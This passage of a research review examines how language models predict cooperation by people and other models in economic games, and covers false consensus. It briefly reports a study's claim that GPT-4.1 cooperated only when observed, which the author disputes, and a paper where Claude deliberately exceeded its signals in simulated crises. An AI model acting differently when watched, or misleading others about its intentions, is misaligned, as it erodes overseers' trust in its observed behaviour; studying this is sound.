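The value of k comes from the questions about defection and unequal offers, so their small remaining errors are no evidence for the account. On the other five questions, GPT-4o was more optimistic about people than the pull can explain, by 10 to 24 points. The pull accounts for about 13 of the 23 points of optimism about first movers, but for only a third of the optimism about returned cooperation. (GPT-4o's beliefs also all fall on the same side of 0.50 as its own choices, a pattern that the section on false consensus examines.)

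The prompt may have helped draw GPT-4o's answers towards the middle. It ends with two sample replies to show the format, and their guesses for the prisoner's dilemma are 50, 50 and 50 in one and 35, 70 and 40 in the other. GPT-4o did not simply copy them, since its average belief about first movers (53) is higher than in both samples and its average belief about cooperation after a defection (33) is lower than in both. Measuring the effect of the samples would require a run with different samples.

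Lu and colleagues did vary other parts of the prompt. Raising the value of a point from 50 cents to $50 or $5,000 moved the average beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma by no more than two percentage points. Telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested lowered its belief about first movers to 46 per cent, and telling it to weigh morality as well as self-interest raised it to 57 per cent.

The wording of the instructions affected the belief about cooperation after a defection much more than the other beliefs. The main results come from a version that the researchers had adapted for a machine. When they used the exact text that the human participants had read, GPT-4o expected 57 per cent of players to cooperate after a defection instead of 33, and it cooperated in that situation 95 per cent of the time instead of 2. It may have misread which option was the cooperative one. Either way, this belief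 cannot reflect a settled view of people. The beliefs about first movers and about returned cooperation changed by at most four points, so the optimism about people that remains in them after allowing for the pull is more robust.

### Models that expect defection

Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models that OpenAI released in 2025. Both nearly always defected and expected most others to defect too.

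| Decision | People's choices | o3-mini: choice / belief | o4-mini: choice / belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | 0.30 | 0.01 / 0.11 | 0.02 / 0.18 |
| Return cooperation | 0.31 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.14 |
| Cooperate after a defection | 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
| Invest | 0.44 | 0.00 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.15 |
| Repay | 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
| Offer an equal split | 0.51 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.16 |
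| Accept an unequal offer | 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.93 |

The errors of o3-mini and o4-mini ran in the opposite directions to GPT-4o's. o3-mini was too cynical about first movers by 19 points when the others were people, and too optimistic by 10 when they were copies. o4-mini was too cynical by 12 points about people and too optimistic by 16 about copies. Most of both models' answers were close to 0 or 1, so they show little pull towards the middle.

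The two models expected people to play like the self-interested player in a game theory textbook, who defects, never repays and accepts any offer that beats rejection. They were nearly right where people do behave this way. Most people accept unequal offers and punish defection. Both models were too cynical about kinder behaviour, especially equal offers. Half of the human proposers made equal offers, but the models expected only 10 and 16 per cent to do so.

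o3-mini and o4-mini reason before they answer, while GPT-4o had to reply at once, but this may not be the reason they are more cynical about people. They are also smaller than GPT-4o, and OpenAI optimised them for mathematics and coding.

A retraining experiment in the same paper shows how easily beliefs can shift. Lu and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to be purely self-interested and another to give equal weight to its own points and to what would happen if everyone acted as it did, using 400 worked prisoner's dilemmas for each. They calculated the correct answers for both versions from the human participants' average beliefs, which were that 33 per cent of others cooperate first, 28 per cent return cooperation and 11 per cent cooperate after a defection.

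After training, the self-interested version predicted that 50 per cent of first movers would cooperate, and the moral version predicted 85 per cent. When the prompt gave no cues about the model's identity, the self-interested version predicted 36 per cent, close to the 33 per cent in its training examples, while the moral version predicted 88 per cent, overestimating people's cooperation by 58 points. The two sets of examples used the same assumptions about other players but differed in how the model itself should act. Training a model to cooperate can apparently also raise its predictions of how often others will cooperate.

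### Predicted generosity in dictator games

A prompt can remove the doubt about the reference group by naming it. In an early test, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*) asked GPT-4 to imagine 1,000 people living in a stated country and estimate how many would make each choice in the dictator game. In this game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The amount the dictator gives cannot depend on any belief about the other player, so the prediction is only about generosity.

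Capraro and colleagues collected the instructions and results of 108 experiments from 12 countries, 94 of which used the standard game. People gave away an average of 30.6 per cent of the money, and GPT-4 predicted 42.4 per cent. It overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 experiments. The error remained when the researchers looked only at experiments published before 2021, the year GPT-4's training data ended, and only at English-speaking countries. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat often failed to understand the task.

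The average prediction of 42.4 per cent is also closer to the middle of the scale than 30.6 per cent, so the error could again come from cautious guessing. The full distribution of gifts, available for 41 experiments, is evidence against this explanation.

| Dictators who gave | Actual share (%) | GPT-4's prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7 | 22.3 |
| Half | 25.9 | 15.7 |
| Everything | 8.5 | 21.6 |

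Capraro and colleagues recorded gifts in tenths, from nothing to everything, which gives eleven possible amounts. A cautious guesser would spread people more evenly over these amounts, moving each share towards one eleventh, or 9.1 per cent. GPT-4's predicted shares for giving nothing and giving half did move that way. But the actual share of people who gave everything was close to 9.1 per cent, and GPT-4 predicted two and a half times as many. This overestimate alone would raise the predicted average gift by 13 points, about the size of the whole error, although GPT-4 also predicted too few people giving half, which offsets some of the increase.

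The way the researchers coded GPT-4's answers adds some uncertainty to the averages. For example, when GPT-4 predicted that 100 people would give "more than half", the researchers divided those people evenly over the steps from 60 to 90 per cent. If "more than half" referred to gifts of just over half, this rule would overstate GPT-4's optimism.

GPT-4 was optimistic in other variants too. In eight experiments the dictator could also take money from the other player, and people took more than they gave, with an average gift of −0.167. GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give than in the standard game, but it still expected a positive average of 0.176. In six other experiments the dictator had to give all or nothing, and only the verb describing the choice varied. When the verb was "boost", 5 per cent of people were altruistic, but GPT-4 predicted 37 per cent. For "steal", the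 actual figure was 29 per cent and the prediction was 55 per cent.

Capraro and colleagues suggest two possible causes: training text that portrays people too favorably, and the later stage of training in which human raters reward the answers they prefer. They could not test either one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a later, public benchmark for the same kind of prediction, so researchers can now repeat the prediction test on newer models.

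### Optimism about kindness and optimism about reasoning

A forecaster can also overestimate how well people reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, overestimating people's kindness leads a forecaster to expect too much cooperation, while overestimating their reasoning leads to expecting too little if they are assumed to want only points, because a player who wants only points and reasons well defects.

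The beauty contest is a game of reasoning in which kindness matters little. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. If the fraction is half, a player who expects the others to average 50 should pick about 25. A player who expects the others to reason this way too should pick about 12, and each further step of this reasoning brings the best choice closer to 0.

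Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models play 16 versions of this game that people had played in earlier studies. The prompt described the opponents, for instance as first-year economics students, and each model played every version 50 times. The models usually picked lower numbers than the people had. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, this is because the models assume people are more logical than they really are.

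A model can pick a low number and still have judged people correctly, because the winning number is only a fraction of the average. If people average 27 and the fraction is a half, the winning number is about 13.5. A better measure is the average the model seems to have expected, which is roughly its own number divided by the fraction. The table gives this expected average for the four versions with 18 players and a known human average.

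| Opponents and fraction | People's average | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27 | 41 | 39 | 25 | 18 | 4 |
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 37 | 33 | 33 | 24 | 22 | 4 |
| First-year economists, 2/3 | 29 | 39 | 36 | 31 | 35 | 24 |
| Conference audience, 2/3 | 19 | 31 | 32 | 23 | 11 | 1 |

A model that expected a lower average than the actual one overrated people's reasoning. This happened in 11 of the 20 cases, and in the other 9 the model underrated it. Llama 4 Maverick overrated people every time, while GPT-4o underrated them in three of the four versions. Alekseenko and colleagues also make the narrower claim that models see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. This claim is better supported, since a person who picks 27 when the fraction is a half seems to expect an average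 of 54.

These expectations are inferred from the models' choices, and the prompt makes that inference less reliable. According to the prompt, each model had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a model that picked 20 may have been imitating an undergraduate instead of predicting what one would pick. Llama's answers also depended on the wording. In the first version in the table, replacing some words with synonyms raised its average pick from 2 to almost 10, which suggests that the average it expected rose from 4 to 20.

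Other beauty contests give mixed results. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, the model players took at most about one step of reasoning, fewer than people in earlier experiments. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played for a £3 prize and picked lower numbers against language models than against other people. Those who did so mentioned the models' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, their cooperativeness. People evidently adjust their forecasts when they know they face a model. GPT-4o did not have this information in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

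Stronger evidence that models overrate people's reasoning comes from a study that directly asked models to predict how people choose between gambles. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. The textbook choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, the average amount it pays. People's choices correlated only 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it gave less rational answers that were closer to the human choices.

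People make a similar assumption about one another, at least when they interpret behaviour. In a second task, Liu and colleagues compared what models and people infer about someone's preferences from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and both resembled those of an observer who assumes others choose rationally.

In the gambling task, the predictions of GPT-4-Turbo, a model related to GPT-4o, correlated 0.41 with expected value when it answered at once and 0.93 when it reasoned step by step. This difference may help explain why, in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o answered at once and overestimated players' kindness, while o3-mini and o4-mini reasoned first and predicted calculating players. Testing this explanation would require putting Lu and colleagues' questions to a single model with and without written reasoning.

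### Evidence from 2026

Both tendencies also appear in how models play. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared models' choices with people's. In most games the models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people were. Few of the studies' abstracts gave the size of the difference. The clearest figure is for GPT-3.5, which cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people.

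Teo's explanation is that models reproduce textbook solutions from their training text, while people depart from those solutions because they can compute only so much. This is hard to reconcile with the figure for GPT-3.5, since the textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. The explanation fits o3-mini and o4-mini much better.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar split in the prisoner's dilemma. Human cooperation rates across studies run from 0.20 to 0.50, but every model it tested either cooperated far more than people do or did not cooperate at all. These choices don't show what the models believed, but a model that used its own behaviour as a guide to people's would badly overestimate or underestimate how often people cooperate.

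*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest source on newer models' direct predictions of human play. It uses data from economic games that people from more than 50 countries played on the teaching platform MobLab. In one task, a model sees a person's earlier rounds and predicts the next. In another, it predicts how a whole population will play the first round. Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did best overall. General-purpose models predicted the population's average behaviour more accurately than models trained specially on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ from one another.

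Huang and colleagues' scores do not show whether newer models are optimistic or cynical about cooperation. The scores are the average absolute error for individuals and, for populations, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions. Neither measure shows the direction of the error, so a model that expects ten points too much cooperation scores the same as one that expects ten points too little. Averaging the signed errors in the individual predictions would show whether a model expects too much or too little cooperation.

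## What language models expect of each other

Hu and colleagues had models predict, in every round, how much the rest of their group would give. The other players were copies of the same model, sometimes joined by programmed players that always gave everything. Hu and colleagues conclude that the programmed players made the models more cynical about the group and less willing to cooperate. But the models could also have just expected each round to resemble the last, in groups where the programmed players kept the average above what the models themselves gave. That explanation fits the results about as well.

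### Copies and programmed givers

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each group of ten played ten rounds and included zero, one or two programmed players. In half the groups, the models saw what each player had given in the previous round, and in the rest they saw only the group's average. Half the groups knew that the game would last ten rounds, while the rest were told that it would continue indefinitely. There were three games for each of the 36 combinations of model and conditions, for a total of 108 games and 972 model players.

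In each round, a model wrote out its reasoning, predicted the others' average contribution and chose its own. According to Hu and colleagues, the prompt contained the rules, the player's wealth and the last round's results. They don't mention any information about who the other players were, so predictions in round 1 had no stated reference group. They also set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary at random, to zero. Copies of a model that read the same prompt therefore give nearly the same answer, so 972 players provide much less independent evidence than 972 people would.

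Players kept their wealth from round to round, so giving in one round could increase what they received in later ones. Within a round, giving a token still costs the giver 0.7 tokens, but each of the other nine players receives 0.3 and can give more later. If those nine keep giving half of what they own, the giver gets back about 0.41 tokens in the next round and 0.75 in the one after, and is then 0.45 tokens ahead. A purely selfish player who expects the others to keep giving half should therefore give until two rounds before the end. This means that generous play in the early rounds is not clear evidence of altruism, and that accurate beliefs about the other players are useful even to a selfish player.

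### How contributions changed

Without programmed players, contributions typically started at about 55 per cent of wealth and fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. One programmed player raised this slope by 2.9 points, which nearly stopped the decline. Two raised it by 4.3 points, so contributions grew by 1.2 points per round. Public feedback raised the slope by 3.1 points, about as much as one programmed player.

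These figures come from a regression with DeepSeek-V3 as the baseline. Compared with that model, GPT-4.1 started 12 points higher and its slope was 0.014 lower, which implies that its contributions fell by about 0.045 per round without programmed players. Gemini-2.5-Flash's slope was 0.044 higher than the baseline, so its contributions rose slightly even without programmed players.

The belief error was 0.050 lower with two programmed players than with none. Hu and colleagues interpret this as pessimism and rule out the idea that programmed players raise cooperation by making models too optimistic. The strategic deviation was also 0.041 lower, which they interpret as free-riding by models that could rely on the programmed players.

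The exception was GPT-4.1, whose strategic deviation became positive in groups with public feedback and two programmed players. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon effect" and suggest that training on human approval taught GPT-4.1 to look cooperative when observed.

### One sum behind two findings

The fall in belief error and the fall in strategic deviation are not independent findings. Suppose that two programmed players give everything and the eight models give an average share C. Each model's nine fellow players are the two programmed ones and seven models, so on average

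others' contribution = (2 + 7C)/9 = C + (2/9)(1 − C)

The models therefore give less than the others do on average, unless they too give everything. Because own contribution equals others' contribution plus belief error plus strategic deviation,

average belief error + average strategic deviation = −(2/9)(1 − C)

In a group without programmed players, this sum is zero. Adding two of them makes it negative, whatever the models believe or want.

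The reported changes in belief error and strategic deviation add up to −0.091, assuming that both refer to groups with two programmed players. The formula gives that sum when C is 0.59. A group that starts at 0.55 and rises by 0.012 per round averages 0.60 over ten rounds, so the published figures are consistent with one another. The experiment could determine only how the 0.091 was divided between the two measures. Models that predicted the others perfectly would have shown no change in belief error and a large fall in strategic deviation, so they would have looked like free riders. Models that gave exactly what they expected from others would have looked like pure cynics.

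The same sum applies to GPT-4.1's reversal. If GPT-4.1 gave 70 per cent in a group with two programmed players, its belief error and deviation would have to add up to −0.067, so an average deviation of +0.02 would require a belief error of −0.087. GPT-4.1 can have given more than it expected from the others only because it underestimated them by even more. It still gave no more than they did, so Hu and colleagues' term "super-cooperation" makes sense only relative to GPT-4.1's own low forecast.

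### Cynicism or a one-round lag

The −0.050 is the difference in belief error between groups with two programmed players and groups with none. It does not by itself establish that models in the groups with two "systematically underestimated" cooperation, as Hu and colleagues write. If the error was +0.03 with no programmed players, for example, it was −0.02 with two, and the models were slightly too optimistic in the first case and slightly too cynical in the second. Hu and colleagues do not report the average belief error in their text.

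A player who expects each round to repeat the last, with no view of others' character, would produce much of the difference. It would be too optimistic by 0.031 where contributions fall by 0.031 per round, and too cynical by 0.012 where they rise by 0.012. The gap between the two is −0.043, close to the reported −0.050. This calculation is approximate and does not come from Hu and colleagues.

Some details of the game change the estimate slightly. The programmed players never change what they give, so when the models' contributions rise by 0.012, the average of a model's nine fellow players rises by only 0.009. In round 1, the models have no earlier round to repeat and no evidence yet that two players will give everything. If all the models start at 55 per cent, the two programmed players raise the true average by ten points, so the same first prediction is ten points lower relative to the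 truth. In groups with anonymous feedback, the average shown apparently included the model's own contribution, which was usually below the others', so a model that repeated this figure would underestimate the others a little more.

| Source of the difference | Effect on average belief error |
|---|---|
| Expecting a repeat of the last round (nine rounds of ten) | −0.036 |
| Predicting in round 1 before seeing the programmed players give | −0.010 |
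| Using a group average that includes one's own contribution (half the groups) | −0.004 |
| Total | −0.050 |
| Reported by Hu and colleagues | −0.050 |

The inputs are too rough to expect such a close match, and a mixture of real scepticism and faster learning could produce the same total. But the lag alone is a simpler explanation, and people show it too. If it explains the whole difference, the models would have to learn faster than the Zurich students, because a player who updated as slowly as those students would show a difference of about −0.10.

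The two explanations imply different results for the groups without programmed players. If the models' predictions lag behind actual contributions, GPT-4.1 should be the most optimistic, because its contributions fell fastest, and Gemini-2.5-Flash should be slightly cynical, because its contributions rose. If the programmed players' generosity makes models suspicious, we have no reason to expect that pattern. Hu and colleagues could check this, since they recorded a prediction and a group average in every round.

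Hu and colleagues' analysis of the models' written reasoning also gives little support to the idea that the models grew more suspicious. They counted Chinese words for risk, betrayal, free-riding and caution, and found 0.83 per 100 characters without programmed players and 0.80 with two. Words for trust rose from 0.21 to 0.22. They interpret the small fall in risk words as a sign that the models felt less need to assess risk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models had become more sceptical of the group.

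### Whether the models became less willing to give

A player's strategic deviation can fall without any change in its willingness to cooperate, because few players match others' contributions one for one. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, told models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family what the other players gave on average and recorded how much each model gave in response. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, depending on the temperature. Smaller models responded less. If a player gives 0.6 points more for each extra point it expects from others, then expecting ten points more will lead it to give six more, and its strategic deviation will fall by four points even though it is just as willing to cooperate.

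Hu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the same slope. A group that starts by giving 55 per cent and declines by 3.1 points per round gives 41 per cent on average, compared with 59 per cent in the groups with two programmed players. The models gave about 18 points more in those groups, and since their deviation fell by 4 points, they must have expected about 22 points more. The slope is therefore roughly 0.8 points of giving for each point of expectation, which is steeper than that of Teo's largest model. If the slope were 0.6, their deviation would have fallen by about 9 points, twice the reported fall. This comparison of averages cannot show that the expectations caused the giving, but it makes Hu and colleagues' phrase "moral hazard" an odd description of what the models did.

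In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, alongside programmed givers. The models free-rode less than a player maximising its own payoff would. In the game, six players with 40 units each give 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone may lose what they have kept. Five programmed partners who always give 4 reach the target by themselves in six rounds, so the model earns most by giving nothing. None of the models consistently did so, and two continued to give even when the outcome could no longer change. Huynh and colleagues asked the models during play which strategy earns more, but not what they expected their partners to give, so the experiment does not show whether the models foresaw their partners' generosity.

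Teo also had Qwen 2.5 models play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. Average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size, whereas people's fell by 0.91. Teo concludes that the models do not update their beliefs during a game. Flat contributions are weak evidence for this, because if every player in a group keeps giving 10 tokens, a player who updates perfectly will keep expecting 10 and has no reason to change its contribution.

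### A final game with strangers

After round 10, Hu and colleagues had each model play one round with "9 new strangers", none of them programmed players. The model kept only its final summary of its beliefs. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 of its 10 tokens, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave much more and GPT-4.1 gave very little. The number of programmed players in the earlier group had no significant overall effect on how much the models gave. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had complied with a local norm without adopting it.

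A conditional cooperator would behave in the same way. After learning that one group is generous, it has little reason to expect the same of nine strangers, and it gives less if it expects less. Separating a change in values from a change in expectations would require the models' predictions about the strangers, but Hu and colleagues report only what the models gave. The incentives also changed, because early gifts could come back through the others' growing wealth in the ten-round game but not in a single round.

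GPT-4.1 was again an exception. After playing with public feedback and two programmed players, it gave the strangers 2.14 tokens more than the other effects in the regression would predict. Hu and colleagues say GPT-4.1 was cooperating only for show in that condition, and they cite its return to self-interest once nobody was watching as confirmation. The extra giving to strangers counts against that explanation.

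### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether a model's behaviour changes depending on what it is told about its opponent. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, in a 20-round public goods game with 10 new points per round and a return of 0.8 for each point given. The researchers told each model in some games that it faced "another AI agent", and in others, falsely, that it faced itself. They also told models to prioritise collective welfare or their own payoff, or gave them no goal.

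In the first study, the models explained their reasoning before each choice and were reminded of the opponent's identity every round. In the second, Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, dropped the reminders and asked only for a number. The table shows how many more points per round a model gave when it was told it was playing against itself, in games where both players had the same instruction.

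| Model | Both collective: study 1 / 2 | Both without a goal: study 1 / 2 | Both selfish: study 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 / −0.47 | +0.51 / +0.30 | +2.98 / +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 / −0.26 | +0.47 / +0.18 | +3.25 / +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 / +0.35 | +0.19 / −0.17 | +1.96 / −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 / −0.08 | +0.11 / −0.40 | +2.64 / −0.63 |

In the first study, models given the collective instruction gave less to a supposed copy of themselves, and models given the selfish instruction gave more. The second study hardly reproduced this pattern. When models had no goal, the difference was never much more than half a point.

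One possible explanation is that the name changed what the models expected. Long and Teplica suggest that a selfish model might expect more cooperation from a copy of itself, and that a collective one might fear being exploited. But they did not ask the models for predictions, and the name could have affected choices in other ways. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated the repeated reminders as a hint. In one game it referred to the "SEVENTH reminder" and wrote that the prompt was increasingly stressing competition.

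The averages are also harder to interpret because both players in a pair received the false information, and each could respond to the other's behaviour. In the first study, Llama 4 Maverick gave more whenever Qwen3 had the selfish instruction and less whenever Qwen3 had the collective one, whatever its own instruction. Qwen3's contributions had moved in the same directions, so Llama may have been following its partner. The first round avoids this problem because neither player has moved yet. Long and Teplica report first-round differences of two to three points for every model except Llama.

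In a third study, the models played real copies of themselves in groups of four. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction gave up to about 2.5 points more when it knew that the others were copies, although it had given less in both earlier studies. Selfish copies of Qwen3 also gave up to 2.5 points more, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Knowing that the others are copies apparently changes how much some models give, but whether they give more or less depends on the group and the prompt. Comparing first-round predictions under the two descriptions would show whether beliefs about the other players explain the change.

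### Expectations inferred from other games

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play the beauty contest, a game won by the guess nearest two thirds of the average. The prompt described the opponents as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you". Twelve models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, typically guessed about 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. These guesses suggest that they expected an average of about 30 from humans and 0 from AI models.

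The expectation about AI models is roughly right if those models also know they face AI. The 21 models that distinguished between humans and AI guessed 5.4 on average against other AI models, so the winning number among them would have been about 3.6. If they had believed they were playing people, their average would have been 19 and the winning number nearly 13. A model's prediction of another model's play should therefore depend on what the other has been told about its opponents.

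Kim interprets the different guesses as self-awareness, but a learned association between AI and textbook play would be enough to produce them. Describing the opponents as "like you" instead of as other AI models lowered the average guess by only about one point. Expecting others to reason perfectly is also not the same as being cynical about their cooperation. GPT-4.1 made the highest opening contribution of the three models in Hu and colleagues' experiment, although it may not have known that the other players were models.

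Offers in an ultimatum game are an even less direct guide to what a model expects. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models divide a sum with a person or another AI model, either of which could reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Averaged over the other conditions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 offered people 27 percentage points more than it offered AI, while Gemma 3 offered people 24 points less. A larger offer could reflect either generosity or an expectation that the other side would reject a smaller one. When Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI with $10 at stake, it offered essentially everything. Expecting rejection doesn't explain this well, because a player who gives away the whole sum earns nothing even if the offer is accepted.

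In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had language models play coordination games that rewarded players either for giving the same answer to an open question, such as naming a city, or for giving different answers. They told the models that the other player was either an identical copy or "another person". This changed how the models wrote about the other player but barely changed their results. When matching was rewarded, copies of a model matched 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people. Copies could match this often without predicting each other, because they tend to give the same answer.

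Labels can matter even when they carry no true information. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) put nine to twenty-five agents from up to five model families into cooperation games. When the agents could see one another's family, they preferred to deal with those that shared their label. They did so even when the researchers shuffled the labels or made them up. The agents may have expected better treatment from their own group or simply preferred it, and only a question about expectations could separate the two. (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) replaces such labels with a numerical measure of similarity, which belongs with false consensus.)

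### How little has been measured

In very few experiments do researchers ask a language model how much other models will cooperate and then compare its prediction with what those models do. The clearest example, by Hu and colleagues, covers three models released between late 2024 and mid-2025, each playing only with copies of itself and programmed players. In the games described earlier, GPT-4o predicted far less cooperation than its own copies showed, but it was asked about "the other subjects", who may have been people.

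Related studies do not include a forecast that researchers could check. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, asked 20 models what share of the money they received players in a trust game would return. They showed a model five earlier decisions, used its prediction to generate five new ones, and repeated the process 30 times, so that the model's own expectations gradually replaced the starting data. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to people's behaviour, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less than the 37 per cent that people return on average. The prompt described an experiment with two groups of players and did not mention AI. Researchers could use the same procedure for AI players by naming them in the description and then recording what they returned.

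*When Agents Lie* (2026) recorded how much models trusted one another in repeated games. In the public goods game, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average trust score of 3.20, GPT-5.2 gave 2.07 and Llama 4 Maverick gave 1.60. These scores are not predictions of contributions, so subtracting actual contributions from them would not measure belief error. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examined what models wrote about their rivals in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap between Claude's signals and its actions to poor judgement, but according to the paper, Claude was deliberately going further than it had signalled. Misreading a rival's motive in this way is a different mistake from expecting too much or too little cooperation.

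A forecast about "another AI agent" would be difficult to score even if researchers had collected one. Teo reports in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that cooperation varied forty-eight-fold among 25 models, so a prediction of 50 per cent could be very optimistic about one model and very cynical about another. Experimenters would have to name the opponent, ask for a numerical forecast before the first move, and compare it with that opponent's play under the same prompt.

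## False consensus, or expecting others to choose as one does oneself

People often predict what strangers will do by starting from what they would do themselves, and psychologists call the resulting error false consensus. A person's own choice is only weak evidence of what other people will choose. The inference can be much more reliable when a language model is predicting a copy of itself, because its own choice can be nearly conclusive evidence of what the copy will choose.

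### The sandwich-board experiment

Ross, Greene and House named the error in their 1977 paper *The “False Consensus Effect”*. In one experiment, they asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get their course credit. After the students had privately agreed or refused, the researchers asked them what percentage of participants would agree.

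| Board | Agreed (%) | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70 | 60.8 | 43.3 |
| "Repent" | 50 | 63.5 | 23.3 |

With both boards, each side believed it was in the majority. But the students who agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" board underestimated their support, guessing 61 per cent when the true figure was 70. Ross and colleagues define false consensus as a difference between two groups, in which people who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it do. Both groups can therefore be wrong in the same direction, as they were here. Ross and colleagues mention pluralistic ignorance as one way this can happen. In a social dilemma, false consensus makes cooperators expect more cooperation than defectors do, but it does not by itself make either group optimistic or cynical.

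The effect is easy to reproduce. In *False Consensus Effect*, Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári describe a 1985 meta-analysis that combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect.

### When one's own choice is good evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected to the word "false". Dawes (1999) argues that one person's behaviour is evidence of how common that behaviour is, and that researchers speak of a false consensus effect only when people generalise from their own behaviour.

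Suppose a player has no idea what share p of the others will cooperate and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The player then learns that one member of the population, namely the player, cooperates. High values of p make this observation more likely, so each value now deserves weight in proportion to p. The probability density changes from 1 everywhere to 2p, and the expected share of cooperators becomes

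∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

By the same reasoning, a player who defects should expect one third of the others to cooperate. That is 33 percentage points lower than a cooperator should expect, and neither player has made a mistake. Averaged over the two boards, the Stanford students' estimates were 62 and 33 per cent, a gap of 29 points, so on this assumption they did not project their own choices onto others too much.

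But the students presumably knew something about their fellow students. If a player starts with the same uniform prior and has seen n other people choose, the player's own choice should move the estimate by 1/(n + 3), which is 33 points when n is 0 and 8 points when n is 10. Ross and colleagues also gave students four written stories that each ended in a choice, and the estimates of students who chose differently were 17 points apart on average. That gap would be about right if what students knew about their peers was as informative as three observed choices. Nobody measured how informative it was, so the 1977 data cannot show whether the consensus was false.

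In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) therefore use a stricter definition, under which the effect exists only if people give their own choice more weight than the choice of a randomly selected person from the same population. To test this, they put students in groups of four and gave each student 10 euros. Each student could start a lottery that took 2 euros from every group member and gave one of them 10. The students then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had started a lottery, and earned 15 euros for an exact answer.

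Before estimating, some students learned how many lotteries their own group had started. All four members of a group then had the same information, so those who had started a lottery should have made the same estimate as those who had not. In seven of the nine groups that contained both kinds of member, the lottery starters gave the lower estimate, so they put too little weight on their own choice. One group was tied, and only one showed false consensus.

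Other students learned only their own payoff, from which they could work out the number of lotteries. For example, a student who had started a lottery and ended with 16 euros could infer that exactly one other member had done so. In this version, all ten mixed groups showed false consensus, often by a wide margin. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people rely on their own choice because they overlook information that takes effort to extract, not because they think they are especially typical. Their earlier experiment, reported in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (2001), also found that people underweight their own choice when they can see other people's.

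Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, reached a different conclusion. They had 122 students agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality test and estimate how many people would agree with each. The students erred towards their own answers, even when the researchers warned them about the bias and showed them the true figure after each estimate. In another experiment, the bias persisted even after participants learned the unanimous responses of 20 other people. The two pairs of researchers asked about very different things, and Engelmann and Strobel paid for accurate estimates. For games, the evidence favours Engelmann and Strobel, who also cite a public goods experiment in which players' estimates showed no false consensus when compared with those of observers.

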